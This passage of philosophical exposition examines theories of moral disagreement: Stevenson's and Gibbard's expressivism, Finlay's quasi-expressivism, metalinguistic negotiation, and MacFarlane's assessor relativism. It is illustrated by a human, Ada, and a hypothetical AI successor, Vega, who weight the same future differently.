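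The example also shows why it is hard to infer a theory of meaning from participants' answers. "Here" changes its reference with the speaker, but most people who know some physics would say that one of these two speakers must be wrong. Likewise, a participant could use "wrong" to mean whatever the speaker's standard would forbid after careful reflection, and still insist that Sam and Velvet can't both be right, because she expects any creature that understood pain to come to condemn the stabbing. To rule this out, researchers would need to tell participants that Velvet's standard permits the stabbing even after such reflection.

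Agreement about meaning also would not settle whether any moral claim is objectively true. As Harman's comparison with motion suggests, he could accept that most people are objectivists and still be a relativist. An objectivist could likewise accept that most people are relativists and think they are mistaken.

People can say that both sides could be correct and still condemn the act. When Velvet had no human feelings but understood that people mind being stabbed, 95 percent of participants said they personally thought the stabbing was wrong, but 70 percent said that only Sam, the human, was correct. So about a quarter condemned the stabbing but would not say that only Sam was correct.

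## Disagreement in attitude

Someone who condemns the stabbing but grants that the alien may be correct about it is still against something the alien accepts. Perhaps Ada and Vega are at odds in the same way. If so, a speaker relativist can give up premise 3, that two parties disagree only if their claims are exclusionary. The relativist can then say that Ada and Vega disagree because Ada is against F and Vega is for it, even though both speak truly.

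### Favouring and planning

Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who developed an early form of expressivism in the 1930s, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude, roughly, when one favours something that the other opposes. The two kinds of disagreement often go together, but Ada and Vega disagree only in attitude, because they have the same estimate of how much friendship would survive in F. If their estimates differed, they would also disagree in belief, and settling that question might bring their attitudes closer.

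MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, quotes Stevenson's two definitions of disagreement in attitude. The first requires that neither party be content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. The second requires only "an opposition of attitudes, both of which cannot be satisfied". The second definition fits Ada's case better, because she may never hear of Vega and so have no wish to change Vega's mind.

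Not every early expressivist tried to save disagreement about values. A. J. Ayer, whose theory resembled Stevenson's, accepted the paradoxical conclusion that people never really dispute questions of value (Plunkett and Sundell 2013, *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*).

Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, built his theory on plans. He holds that to judge that one ought to pack is to plan to pack. A person disagrees with a state of mind if she could not get into it without changing her mind. To make this precise, Gibbard imagines someone with a complete opinion about what the world is like and a complete plan for every situation she could be in. He calls this combination a *hyperstate*. An ordinary judgment rules out some hyperstates, and two judgments disagree if between them they rule out every hyperstate.

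Suppose Vega judges that anyone who can bring F about ought to do so, and Ada judges that they ought not to. We can write a hyperstate as a pair (*w*, *p*), where *w* is a complete picture of the facts and *p* is a complete plan. Vega's judgment fits only pairs in which *p* includes bringing F about if one can, while Ada's fits only pairs in which *p* includes not doing so. No pair fits both judgments, even though Ada and Vega accept the same facts.

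Ada can have a plan about F even though she will never be able to bring it about, because Gibbard counts contingency plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face. Ada can plan for having Vega's power over the future, but she has to do so using her own weights. If she imagined acquiring Vega's weights too, she might well plan to bring F about, and the conflict would disappear.

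### A relativist's version

Expressivists think Ada's verdict expresses an attitude or a plan and does not describe F by any standard. Speaker relativists think Ada is stating the fact that F fails by her own standard. But she can still reveal an attitude by doing so, just as someone who says "That dog bites" usually reveals that she wants people to keep away from it.

Harman explained moral disagreement along these lines. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, develop this explanation with an example from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes that he ought to tell on Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but most readers think he ought not to. Suppose that Huck and these readers subscribe to different moral standards. On a contextualist view, Huck believes that his standard requires him to tell on Jim, the readers believe that their standard does not,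 and all of them may be right.

But Björnsson and Finlay point out that subscribing to a moral standard generally involves preferring that people conform to it. Huck's belief about his standard and his preference for conformity to it commit him to favouring telling on Jim, while the readers' belief and preference commit them to opposing it. The beliefs are compatible, but they lead to opposed attitudes towards the same act. Likewise, Vega wants futures that pass when judged by Vega's weights and knows that F does, so Vega favours F. Ada wants futures that pass when judged by hers and knows that F does not, so she opposes it.

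Finlay calls this account quasi-expressivist. Like expressivism, it locates the disagreement in the attitudes that speakers express, but it does not make those attitudes part of what moral words mean. It can therefore keep the advantages that made contextualism attractive. Expressivism may not explain disagreement any better, since Dreier has challenged expressivists to explain why two such attitudes amount to a disagreement at all.

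The account also explains agreement. A future G in which human continuation, friendship and discovery all rate 10 would score 100 on both sets of weights, so Ada and Vega would both call it good. According to contextualism, they would be saying different things, and one could be true while the other was false. Yet we would naturally say they agree that G is good. Finlay calls this the problem of lost agreement and thinks philosophers have largely overlooked it. If agreement can consist in shared attitudes, Ada and Vega agree because they both favour G.

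It is harder to say which attitude a moral judgment expresses. Björnsson and Finlay credit Jonas Olson with observing that someone might want everybody to follow a rule requiring them to give him money, without regarding it as a moral rule. Michael Ridge gave them an opposite example, in which a person sincerely subscribes to a moral standard but hopes that a political opponent breaks it and so proves unfit for office. Preferring that people conform to a standard is therefore not sufficient for subscribing to it morally, and a person who does subscribe to it can lack that preference on some occasions.

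### Two ways for attitudes to conflict

MacFarlane distinguishes two things that Stevenson's phrase "disagreement in attitude" could mean. An attitude is *noncotenable* with a person's current attitudes if she could not coherently adopt it without dropping one of them. Two attitudes are not *jointly satisfiable* if no state of the world could satisfy both.

Noncotenability applies to beliefs as well as wants. If one forecaster is 70 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and another is 80 percent confident, both expect rain, but neither could adopt the other's confidence without changing their mind. Similarly, if Jane likes Bob and Sarah hates him, Jane could not adopt Sarah's attitude and keep her own.

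Two of MacFarlane's examples show that either relation can hold without the other. Alvin and Melvin both want to eat the same cupcake. Their attitudes are cotenable, because each has a desire *to eat that cupcake*, but only one of them can get what he wants. Meg wants to eat only the frosting and Peg wants to eat only the cake. Meg could not coherently have both desires, but she and Peg can share the cupcake and both be satisfied.

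This depends on how we describe a desire. If Alvin wants *that Alvin eat the cupcake* and Melvin wants *that Melvin eat it*, Alvin could not coherently add Melvin's desire to his own. MacFarlane does not try to settle which description is right, but the choice matters for creatures that care about different parts of the universe.

### Four cases

Whether Ada and Vega have conflicting attitudes depends on what they care about and what kind of mind Vega has.

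| | Could Ada adopt Vega's attitude and keep her own? | Could both get what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| They want incompatible futures for the same world | No | No |
| Each cares only about its own region | Not if both desires are about "my region" | Yes |
| Ada dies before Vega exists | No | No |
| Vega has the word but nothing like approval | There is no attitude to adopt | Vega wants nothing |

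The same-world case is the simplest. Ada wants F not to happen, and Vega wants it to happen. Ada could not coherently want both outcomes, and no future would satisfy both Ada and Vega. This conflict would exist even if neither of them had a word for "good".

Suppose that Ada cares only about the Solar System and Vega only about a distant galaxy, and neither can affect the other's region. Vega turns that galaxy into something like F, while the Solar System goes on as Ada would like. If Ada wants *my region* not to be like F and Vega wants *my region* to be like F, their desires are noncotenable but jointly satisfiable, like Meg's and Peg's. If Vega instead wants *that galaxy* to be like F, Ada could adopt this desire without giving anything up, since she doesn't care what happens there.

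Ada could still truly say that what Vega has made is not good, because it scores 14 on her weights. But if she has no attitude towards it, she expresses nothing that conflicts with Vega's approval, and the relativist has to say that she and Vega do not disagree about that galaxy. An objectivist will find this implausible, because distance should make no difference to whether F is good. The relativist can reply that people who call a distant atrocity bad are rarely indifferent to it. If Ada disapproves of F wherever it occurs, her disapproval is noncotenable with Vega's approval, even if she would never try to interfere.

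Ada dies before anyone builds Vega, but this makes less difference. She wanted F never to happen, whether or not she would see it, so Vega frustrates her desire by bringing F about centuries later. MacFarlane treats disagreement as a relation between a person and an attitude that someone has in a particular context, and that context may be in another century. Plunkett and Sundell also think an account of disagreement should allow people to disagree with their past selves, as Barack Obama came to do about gay marriage.

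However, people who live at different times can have noncotenable desires without disagreeing. Suppose Ada wants silence *now*, and three hundred years later Vega wants noise *now*. Neither could adopt the other's desire while keeping their own, but their desires don't conflict. This problem doesn't arise with F, because Ada and Vega have the same future in mind.

Vega might also judge something Ada has already done. Suppose Ada spent her savings on visiting a dying friend, and Vega thinks she ought to have bought a telescope instead. Vega can no longer do anything to stop her. Björnsson and Finlay face the same difficulty with Huck, a fictional character from the past, and they answer it with Gibbard's contingency plans. Readers who say that Huck ought not to tell on Jim are settling what to do in a situation like his. Ada and Vega would then disagree about what to do in a situation like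 Ada's.

In the remaining case, Vega calls a future "good" if it scores 50 or more on Vega's weights, but Vega does not like, want or plan for such futures. Ada and Vega therefore have neither kind of conflict in attitude. Ada also accepts Vega's claim that F passes on those weights, so they have nothing left to disagree about.

This result does not extend to every machine without feelings, because disagreement in plan does not require warmth or revulsion. If Vega felt nothing but organised everything it did around bringing F about, its plan would still conflict with Ada's. Lyra, the successor whose monitoring routine merely logs futures as "dax", also pursues F, so its plans conflict with Ada's too. But the label plays no part in those plans, so Lyra does not express the conflict by calling F "dax".

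Internalists will accept the result for a Vega that approves of nothing, because they think moral judgment is essentially connected to motivation, so such a Vega makes no moral judgments. But the connection may be looser than the attitude account needs. MacFarlane quotes T. M. Scanlon's objection to Gibbard that judging one has most reason to defy a bully, and getting oneself to defy him, "seem to be two different things". Suppose Ada becomes so depressed that she no longer cares what happens to the world, yet still says that F would not be good. It would be strange if her depression had ended her disagreement with Vega. A relativist can say that she still subscribes to her standard, since subscribing involves only a *general* preference for conformity to it. But then her disagreement with Vega no longer depends on what she wants now.

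### Is a conflict of wants enough?

Many philosophers grant that Ada and Vega want different things but deny that this is the kind of disagreement they were looking for. MacFarlane (2016), in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, makes a similar complaint about Andy Egan's proposal that when one person calls Vegemite tasty and another says it is not, they are trying to change their conversation in incompatible ways. MacFarlane agrees that this is a kind of disagreement, but so is the one that arises when he proposes going to the cinema and someone else would rather go to the ballet. He thinks the dispute about Vegemite is more robust than that, because if one assertion is accurate, the other is not.

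On the attitude account, Ada and Vega are like the people planning their evening, except that much more depends on the outcome. The ballet-goer does not deny anything the cinema-goer has said. If Ada's quarrel with Vega is of the same kind, she can oppose F but cannot think Vega is mistaken about it.

People who share all their values can still have conflicting wants. Two successors with exactly Vega's weights might each want to be the one who makes a great discovery. They cannot both succeed, but they would give the same verdict on every future. The attitude account therefore has to exclude such rivalry and count only attitudes that come from the standards behind people's verdicts. This restriction is reasonable, but it requires a definition of a moral attitude, which Björnsson and Finlay found hard to give.

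MacFarlane's own book contains one response to his complaint. He thinks we should ask which kinds of disagreement a dispute contains, and that it is a mistake to ask what "real" disagreement is. He grants that noncotenable attitudes are enough to explain why people argue about taste. Someone who likes licorice may want a friend to like it too and may point out features of the flavour. These remarks work much like premises, but they are meant to change the friend's taste rather than a belief. Yalland (2024), in *Us and Them*, goes further and argues that no single definition covers every case of disagreement. Ordinary usage is also fairly permissive. In the study about the film and the restaurant, most participants judged that two friends disagreed when only their intentions clashed.

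This makes it hard to deny that a conflict of attitudes is a disagreement. But a critic can accept that and still say that Ada and Vega seem to disagree in a stronger sense. Ada would naturally reply to Vega, "That's false", which nobody says to a friend who likes a different restaurant.

Björnsson and Finlay suggested that when Ada says this, she is rejecting what Vega's sentence would mean if Ada used it, namely that F passes on Ada's weights. Finlay no longer thinks this explanation is sufficient. By the same reasoning, if someone says "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner", a friend who prefers Thai could answer "That's false", meaning that the friend does not prefer Mexican, but this answer would be bizarre. Finlay now also relies on his point that ordinary speakers overlook the relativity of moral words but not that of "I".

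That may be true of most humans, but Ada and Vega know all the facts, presumably including what their words mean. If contextualism is correct, we should expect them to stop saying "That's false" to each other but keep opposing each other's plans. Finlay can accept this prediction, since he suspects that people become more reluctant to call a moral claim false the more aware they are that it is relative. But the attitude account then preserves only part of how the disagreement first appeared. It implies that Ada is right to think she and Vega are opposed, but would be mistaken if she thought Vega had said something false.

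### Disagreement in one direction

Some evidence suggests that disagreement is not always a matter of contradiction. Finlay cites Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, among others, for cases in which A seems to disagree with B, but B does not seem to disagree with A. Contradiction alone cannot explain these cases, because if A's claim excludes B's, then B's also excludes A's.

A story that Björnsson and Finlay discuss for another purpose suggests how such a case could arise. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and the water is rising. A man called Agent can block one shaft with sandbags. All ten miners will live if he blocks the right shaft and drown if he blocks the wrong one. If he blocks neither, nine are certain to live. Agent thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so he expects blocking one to save five miners on average. He therefore concludes that he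 ought to block neither.

Then a physicist, whose instruments show that the miners are in shaft A, judges that Agent ought to block A and thinks his conclusion is wrong. But if Agent learned only that someone who knew where the miners were thought he ought to block one of the shafts, he would ask which one, not think that person wrong. Björnsson and Finlay observe that people generally use their own information to correct others' "ought" judgments only when they themselves are better informed.

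Joint satisfaction does not explain the asymmetry any better than contradiction does. If carrying out the physicist's plan prevents Agent from carrying out his, then carrying out his also prevents her from carrying out hers. Noncotenability may explain it better. The physicist could adopt Agent's plan only by disregarding something she knows, whereas Agent could adopt hers just by learning something. If he had always planned to block neither shaft unless he found out where the miners were, he would not even have to change his plan. MacFarlane notes that Gibbard does not count moving from uncertainty to certainty as a change of mind.

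Such cases are further evidence against premise 3, but the case of Ada and Vega is not one of them. Ada and Vega know the same things, so neither has a reason to defer to the other.

The miners example also helps answer an objection from Brian Weatherson. If contextualism is correct, Huck's belief that he ought to tell on Jim may be both true and justified. Yet most people would deny that Huck *knew* he ought to tell on Jim. We seem to use Huck's standard when we report what he believed, and our own when we report what he knew. Weatherson finds this kind of shift in a word unacceptable. Björnsson and Finlay reply that "might" shifts in the same way. The physicist can say that Agent believes the miners might be in shaft B, but she would not say he knows they might be there, because she knows they are in A.

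### Arguing over how to use "good"

Other contextualists think the conflict is about the word "good" itself. Plunkett and Sundell start from the fact that people can disagree through what they convey, even if everything they literally say is true. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another answers, "No, it has two." On a familiar theory of number words, "one" literally means *at least* one, so both statements are true. The speakers disagree because the first has conveyed that the nucleus has *exactly* one.

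People can also convey how to use a word. Chris Barker imagines a party at which everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone replies, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns something about how local people use "tall" but nothing about Feynman's height.

Plunkett and Sundell describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted their chili. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it is not. They agree about what it tastes like, and no one has fixed how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. Each may be speaking truly by his or her own threshold while urging the other to adopt it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people argue about how best to use a word by using it in competing ways. The choice of threshold matters to Oscar and Callie because cooks who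 agree that a dish is "spicy" usually stop adding spice.

Ada and Vega could be negotiating over "good" in the same way. When Ada says "F is not good", she truly says that F fails on her weights, and she also urges others to use "good" in a way that excludes F. How people use the word is worth arguing about because they tend to pursue what they call good. Stevenson similarly thought in 1938 that in many disputes people try to change which features a word describes while keeping the favourable or unfavourable feeling it carries.

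Khoo and Knobe give a more formal version, in which people who make moral claims propose changes to the norms of their conversation. Suppose a conversation has not settled whether its norms are Ada's weights or Vega's. We can represent the conversation as a set of two possible contexts, {*a*, *v*}, where F fails in *a* and passes in *v*. By saying "F is good", Vega proposes to eliminate *a* and leave {*v*}. By denying it, Ada proposes to eliminate *v* and leave {*a*}. The proposals are incompatible because accepting both would leave the empty set.

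If neither gives way, both contexts remain and the conversation still has no settled norms. On Khoo and Knobe's theory, both claims are then neither true nor false. This explains how two people can disagree without either saying anything false, but it gives up the relativist's original result that both speak truly. Khoo and Knobe intend the theory as a proof of concept and leave room for other explanations, including the attitude account.

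### Finlay's comparison

Finlay agrees that moral arguments often involve metalinguistic disputes, but he denies that this is the disagreement relativists seemed to have lost. When Ada and Vega give opposite verdicts on F, the most obvious issue is whether F should happen, and how to talk about F is at best a side issue.

He also points out that people can disagree in separate conversations. Jeremy tells John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs, while Immanuel tells Gottfried that one ought to. They disagree about what to do when a maniac asks a question, but neither needs to have a view about the other's conversation. Jeremy might even think that Immanuel is right to tell Gottfried this, because Jeremy believes that Gottfried perversely tries to do whatever he thinks he ought not to do.

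People can also disagree without saying anything. A defender of the metalinguistic account might say that these people have conflicting preferences about how to talk, but Finlay replies that people can have such preferences for irrelevant reasons. Suppose Ada and her neighbour are both horrified by F. Ada hopes successors will keep calling it good, because this warns humans about what the successors are planning. Her neighbour hopes they will stop, because it might persuade some humans. Ada and her neighbour disagree about what successors should say, but not about whether F is good.

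Ada and Vega both call G good, but they have different views about which weights should govern the word. If their dispute about F is really about those weights, it is also hard to see what they agree on in the case of G.

Khoo and Knobe defend the metalinguistic account by restricting it to the *activity* of disagreeing. When two people converse, researchers can check whether it is appropriate for one to answer "No", but when two people never meet, researchers have only a direct intuition about whether they disagree. It is also unclear what a disagreement between people who say nothing could reveal about the meaning of words. Finlay answers that the traditional problem always included people who never converse. Khoo and Knobe's account could be correct and still not apply to Ada if she dies before Vega exists.

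Plunkett and Sundell do not accept the restriction. They treat disagreement as a state in which people accept things that place incompatible demands on them. David Lewis and Hegel could disagree about philosophical method, although Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born. Similarly, Ada and Vega could disagree if Ada held that "good" should not apply to F and Vega held that it should, even if neither ever spoke. But this account does not answer the objection that Ada might have tactical reasons for wanting successors to call F good.

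People might instead disagree about which moral standard to *accept*, whether or not they talk about it. Finlay attributes a view of this kind to Alex Silk. This view makes sense of silent disagreement, but the dispute is then no longer about language. It also makes disagreements too hard to tell apart. If Jeremy said nothing about maniacs but claimed that magistrates should sometimes convict innocent people for the greater good, he would reveal the same standard and so have exactly the same disagreement with Immanuel, even though they had talked about different acts.

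Defenders could say instead that Ada opposes accepting any standard on which F passes, and that Vega favours accepting such a standard. This distinguishes F from other futures and allows Ada and Vega to agree about G. But Finlay argues that we might then as well say that Ada and Vega have opposed attitudes towards F itself, because someone who favours a standard and believes that F meets it can be expected to favour F.

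The metalinguistic account has an advantage over the attitude account, because people readily say "That's false" when arguing over how to use a word. Finlay suggests that attitude theorists could use the same explanation for why people say this and still locate the disagreement in people's attitudes. He admits that the explanation may not be general enough, since people also call private judgments and claims made in other conversations false.

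Finlay is defending his own theory here, but the chili example also supports his view. Oscar and Callie care whether they call the chili spicy because one of them wants to add more spice and the other does not. If they stopped using the word, they would still have to decide whether to add more. Ada and Vega could likewise give up "good" and speak only of "Ada-good" and "Vega-good". They would then have no word left to negotiate over, but Ada would still want to prevent F.

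## Judgments that cannot both be accurate

On the attitude account, Ada can oppose F and try to stop Vega, but she must admit that Vega speaks truly in calling F good. Assessor relativism would let her say that Vega is wrong, because whoever assesses the two verdicts applies one standard to both. MacFarlane developed the view for words such as "tasty" and "might", but has not extended it to "good" himself.

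### Accepting and rejecting the same claim

In his 2006 paper, MacFarlane argues that one party can accept a claim that another rejects without the two disagreeing. His examples have nothing to do with values.

In one, a person asserts "It is night" at midnight and another denies it at eight in the morning, yet they do not disagree. Many philosophers would say that the two speakers were not addressing the same claim, since the first claimed that it was night *at midnight* and the second did not deny that. So MacFarlane adds an example in which the claim does not change with time. Jane, in the actual world, asserts that Mars has two moons. June, her counterpart in another possible world (another way things could have been), denies this because Mars has three moons in her world. Each is right about her own world, and MacFarlane thinks they do not really disagree. He returned to the example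 in *Assessment Sensitivity* but put little weight on it, admitting that it is hard to have stable intuitions about it.

These pairs involve no conflict over who is right. MacFarlane calls an acceptance *accurate* if the claim is true in the circumstances that matter for assessing the acceptance, and a rejection accurate if the claim is false in those circumstances. For "It is night", the circumstances are the speaker's world and time. Accuracy therefore applies to a particular act or state of mind, and truth to the claim itself. An assertion made at midnight can be accurate even if the claim is false by eight in the morning.

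Adding the requirement that the two parties are not both accurate does not help much. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that Socrates is sitting, Tom rejects this at midnight, and Socrates happens to be sitting at both times. Tom is inaccurate, but he does not disagree with Mary. Requiring that they *cannot* both be accurate is not quite enough either. If Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is either odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight, Tom cannot be accurate. But they still do not disagree, because Mary was thinking about noon and Tom about midnight.

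MacFarlane used "cannot both be accurate" as a working test in 2006 despite this flaw. In the book he instead requires that one party's accuracy *preclude* the other's. He does not define "preclude", but relies on an intuitive grasp of the word and a few formal features, including that preclusion always holds in both directions. Tom is wrong about the flies whether or not Mary is right, so her accuracy does not preclude his.

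Ada and Vega are talking about the same future in the same world, so a difference in time or world cannot make both their verdicts accurate. Whether both can be accurate depends on which standard matters for assessing them.

### Use and assessment

The *context of use* of a claim is the situation in which someone makes it, including the speaker, the time, the world and the speaker's standard. A *context of assessment* is a situation from which someone judges the claim. Vega's statement that F is good has one context of use but indefinitely many contexts of assessment, including Ada's, Vega's own, and Vega's a thousand years later. According to MacFarlane, no context of assessment is the correct one, and Vega cannot make one correct by having a particular audience in mind.

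MacFarlane illustrates the idea with an invented word, "noy", which works like "now" except that it picks out the time of assessment instead of the time of speaking. Suppose Jim is hungry at noon but not at one o'clock. If someone says at noon, "Jim is hungry now," the statement is true whenever anyone assesses it. If she says, "Jim is hungry noy," her statement is true as assessed at noon and false as assessed at one. MacFarlane concedes that "noy" is a silly word with no obvious use, but it is easy enough to understand. An assessor relativist thinks that "good" depends on the assessor's standard in the same way that "noy" depends on the assessor's time.

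### Two rules for accuracy

Let *p* be the claim that F is good. Relative to a world *w* and a standard *s*, *p* is true at the pair ⟨*w*, *s*⟩ if F's ratings in *w*, weighted by the weights in *s*, add up to 50 or more, and false otherwise. For any context *c*, let *w*(*c*) be the world of *c* and *s*(*c*) the standard of the person in *c*.

MacFarlane's 2006 paper contains two rules for accuracy, which he states for standards of taste. Put in terms of Ada's and Vega's standards, they are:

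- **Speaker rule.** An acceptance of *p* in context *c*₁ is accurate if and only if *p* is true at ⟨*w*(*c*₁), *s*(*c*₁)⟩. A rejection is accurate if and only if *p* is false there.
- **Assessor rule.** An acceptance of *p* in context *c*₁ is accurate, as assessed from context *c*₂, if and only if *p* is true at ⟨*w*(*c*₁), *s*(*c*₂)⟩. A rejection is accurate, as assessed from *c*₂, if and only if *p* is false there.

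The speaker rule gives nonindexical contextualism, the view Brogaard defends, on which both verdicts are accurate no matter who is assessing them.

The assessor rule gives assessor relativism, and on this rule the two verdicts are never accurate together:

1. Choose any context of assessment and call its standard *s*. Ada and Vega share a world, *w*.
2. As assessed from that context, Vega's acceptance is accurate only if *p* is true at ⟨*w*, *s*⟩.
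3. As assessed from the same context, Ada's rejection is accurate only if *p* is false at ⟨*w*, *s*⟩.
4. No claim is both true and false at the same pair.
5. So the two verdicts are not both accurate as assessed from that context, and the same reasoning works for every other context.

Suppose a third party, Sami, gives a weight of 2 to human continuation, 2 to friendship and 6 to discovery, with the usual pass mark of 50. For Sami, F scores 62.

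| Assessor | Weights | Score of F | Vega's "F is good" | Ada's "F is not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5, 4, 1 | 14 | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Vega | 0, 1, 9 | 91 | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Sami | 2, 2, 6 | 62 | Accurate | Inaccurate |

Sami's agreement with Vega does not settle the dispute, because it depends on the weights he happens to have. Someone with weights of 4, 4 and 2 would give F a score of 24 and side with Ada. A majority vote would not settle it either, since no context of assessment is more correct than another.

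The assessor supplies only the standard, while the facts come from the world in which the speaker made the claim. MacFarlane imagines calling a plate of fresh pasta tasty at noon. By three o'clock it has hardened in the sun, but anyone who assesses the remark then has to consider the flavour the pasta had at noon. Likewise, Ada cannot make Vega's verdict inaccurate by pretending that F contains less discovery than it does.

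MacFarlane borrows the philosopher John Perry's distinction between what a claim is *about* and what it *concerns*. According to ordinary contextualism, Vega's statement is partly about Vega's weights. On the speaker rule, it is about F alone but still concerns Vega's weights, because its accuracy depends on them. On the assessor rule, it is not about any particular standard and does not concern one.

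Both rules have some advantages over ordinary contextualism because they treat Ada and Vega as judging the same claim. "Vega believes that F is good" correctly reports Vega's belief even when Ada says it. Both rules also fit the ordinary use of "true", since the claim that F is good is true if and only if F is good, whatever standard we use. That explains why "Vega says something true when calling F good, but F is not good" sounds like nonsense. Under either rule, Ada can say that what Vega said is false. But under the speaker rule she must accept that Vega's assertion was still accurate, while under the assessor rule she can also call it inaccurate.

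### Joint accuracy and joint reflexive accuracy

In the sixth chapter of *Assessment Sensitivity*, where he separates the kinds of disagreement, MacFarlane gives two definitions that apply to accuracy:

- **Preclusion of joint accuracy.** The accuracy of one party's attitudes, assessed from any context at all, precludes the accuracy of the other party's attitude or speech act, assessed from that very context.
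- **Preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy.** The accuracy of one party's attitudes, assessed from that party's own context, precludes the accuracy of the other party's attitude or speech act, assessed from the other party's own context.

We check for joint accuracy by reading along a single row of the table of assessors. No row has "Accurate" twice, so joint accuracy is precluded. We check for joint reflexive accuracy by taking the verdict on Ada's judgment from Ada's row and the verdict on Vega's judgment from Vega's row. Both verdicts are "Accurate", so joint reflexive accuracy is not precluded.

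For an objectivist, the two definitions never come apart. If "good" named one property for everybody, every row of the table would be the same, and a verdict that was inaccurate for Ada would be inaccurate for Vega as well. The main theories can be arranged by how much conflict they find between the two verdicts:

| Theory | Could Ada accept what Vega says without changing her mind? | Could both verdicts be accurate as assessed from one context? | Could each be accurate as assessed from its own context? |
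|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contextualism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonindexical contextualism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor relativism | No | No | Yes |
| Objectivism | No | No | No |

MacFarlane thinks we should want the "Yes" for assessor relativism in the case of taste. People who argue about licorice treat each other as wrong, but they don't expect a new fact to settle the argument, as one might settle an argument about the age of the earth. It is less obvious whether we should want the same result for F. Someone who thinks F would be a catastrophe may feel that Vega's verdict is inaccurate from every perspective, including Vega's own.

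### When to assert and when to retract

So far we have only a rule for applying the phrase "accurate as assessed from Ada's context." The philosopher Michael Dummett used chess to explain why such a rule is not enough. A Martian could learn which arrangements of pieces count as winning and still believe that players try to avoid them. The Martian could define winning correctly but would not understand what it is. Similarly, MacFarlane thinks that we understand a theory of truth only when we know how it affects what people should say.

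His first norm, as MacFarlane (2021) states it in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, is that people ought to assert only what is accurate as assessed from their current context. Ada may therefore say that F is not good, and Vega may say that it is. But the speaker rule gives the same result, because the context of use and the context of assessment are the same when a person is deciding what to say. If this were the only norm, the two rules would not differ in practice.

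The difference appears when people look back at their earlier assertions. Under MacFarlane's second norm, they ought to *retract* an assertion if it is not accurate as assessed from their current context. Someone who retracts an assertion no longer has to defend it, and other people may no longer rely on her word for it.

Suppose Ada writes "F is not good" and later comes to hold Vega's weights. Under either rule, she should now say that F is good and that what she wrote is false. But under the speaker rule her old assertion was accurate, because F scored 14 on the weights she held when she made it, so she can let it stand. Under the assessor rule it is inaccurate, because F scores 91 on her current weights, so she has to take it back.

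Retracting an assertion does not mean admitting that one should never have made it. In one of MacFarlane's examples, someone has good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch and says so, then takes it back when Aunt Sally calls to say that he has broken his leg. The speaker was still reasonable to make the assertion. Ada's original assertion was proper too, but she already knew all the facts and has changed her standard, whereas the speaker in the lunch example has gained evidence.

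These norms don't require Vega to retract its assertion just because F scores 14 for Ada. Vega would have to retract it only if Vega's own weights changed enough for F to fail. Ada can therefore say that Vega's assertion is inaccurate and also that Vega was permitted to make it and stand by it. MacFarlane adds that whether someone has followed the norms does not vary with the assessor, so Ada, Vega and Sami should all agree that Vega has followed them.

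Other relativists, especially Max Kölbel, call cases like this *faultless disagreement*. MacFarlane recommends avoiding the phrase because "faultless" can mean too many things. From Ada's point of view, Vega's assertion may be well justified and breaks no norm, but it is neither true nor accurate.

Beliefs are harder to fit into this picture. MacFarlane imagines two men, Alberto and Bernardo, walking through a garden. Alberto plants flags that read "Viola is the loveliest woman on earth", while Bernardo carries a single flag with the same message. Then they both see Cynthia and change their minds. Bernardo only has to repaint his flag, but Alberto has to go back and collect all of his. Assertions are like Alberto's flags and beliefs are like Bernardo's, because a person who stops believing something has no earlier belief left to take back.

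MacFarlane concludes that if creatures had beliefs but never made assertions, nothing in practice would show whether the speaker rule or the assessor rule applied to them. This matters little for Ada, who speaks a language in which people make and retract claims, but it could matter for a successor. If Vega used its verdict that F was dax only in its own planning and never told anyone, nothing it did would settle whether Ada's standard could be used to assess that verdict. The assessor rule would apply to the verdict only if Ada could report it with her own word "good", which is again a question of translation.

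### Answering a challenge

People retract only their own assertions, so retraction may seem a roundabout way to explain a conflict between two parties. MacFarlane considers a more direct norm, on which people may *reject* someone else's assertion if it is not accurate as assessed from their own context. He does not adopt it in the book because he finds it clearer that people retract assertions than that they perform a separate act of rejecting them. But in his 2016 replies to critics, he grants that a norm of rejection might be cleaner in some ways.

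MacFarlane's 2006 paper already had an account of how two parties should argue. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. MacFarlane holds that anyone who asserts something commits to defending its accuracy. Someone else may challenge the assertion if she has good grounds for thinking it inaccurate as assessed from *her* context. The asserter answers successfully by showing that it was accurate as assessed from *his*.

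Ada can therefore challenge Vega by pointing out that humanity dies out in F, that friendship almost vanishes, and that F scores 14. These are good grounds by her standard. Vega can answer that F scores 91, which is a complete defence by Vega's standard. Ada will not think this answers her challenge, and she is entitled to repeat it. MacFarlane says that this can go on "until the game gets boring", and that only a change in at least one party's standard will resolve it.

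MacFarlane suggests that people have words like "fun", instead of just talking about what they like, because these words lead to arguments of this kind. If one person says that skiing is fun and another denies it, the second is trying to change the first's attitude to skiing, not pointing out an error in how he applied his own standard. People find controversy uncomfortable, so these arguments encourage them to bring their standards closer together, which is often useful to them.

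That explanation is plausible for humans who have to live with one another, but it gives Vega much less reason to argue. Vega may feel no discomfort at being contradicted and may have nothing to gain from sharing a standard with a woman who died centuries ago. The assessor rule would still make their verdicts incompatible, but arguing about them would no longer serve the purpose MacFarlane describes.

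### MacFarlane's position on morality

According to the preface to *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane came to relative truth by considering statements about the future, such as predictions about matters not yet settled. MacFarlane did not set out to defend moral relativism, and later applied the idea to what is tasty, what people know, what might be the case and what people ought to do.

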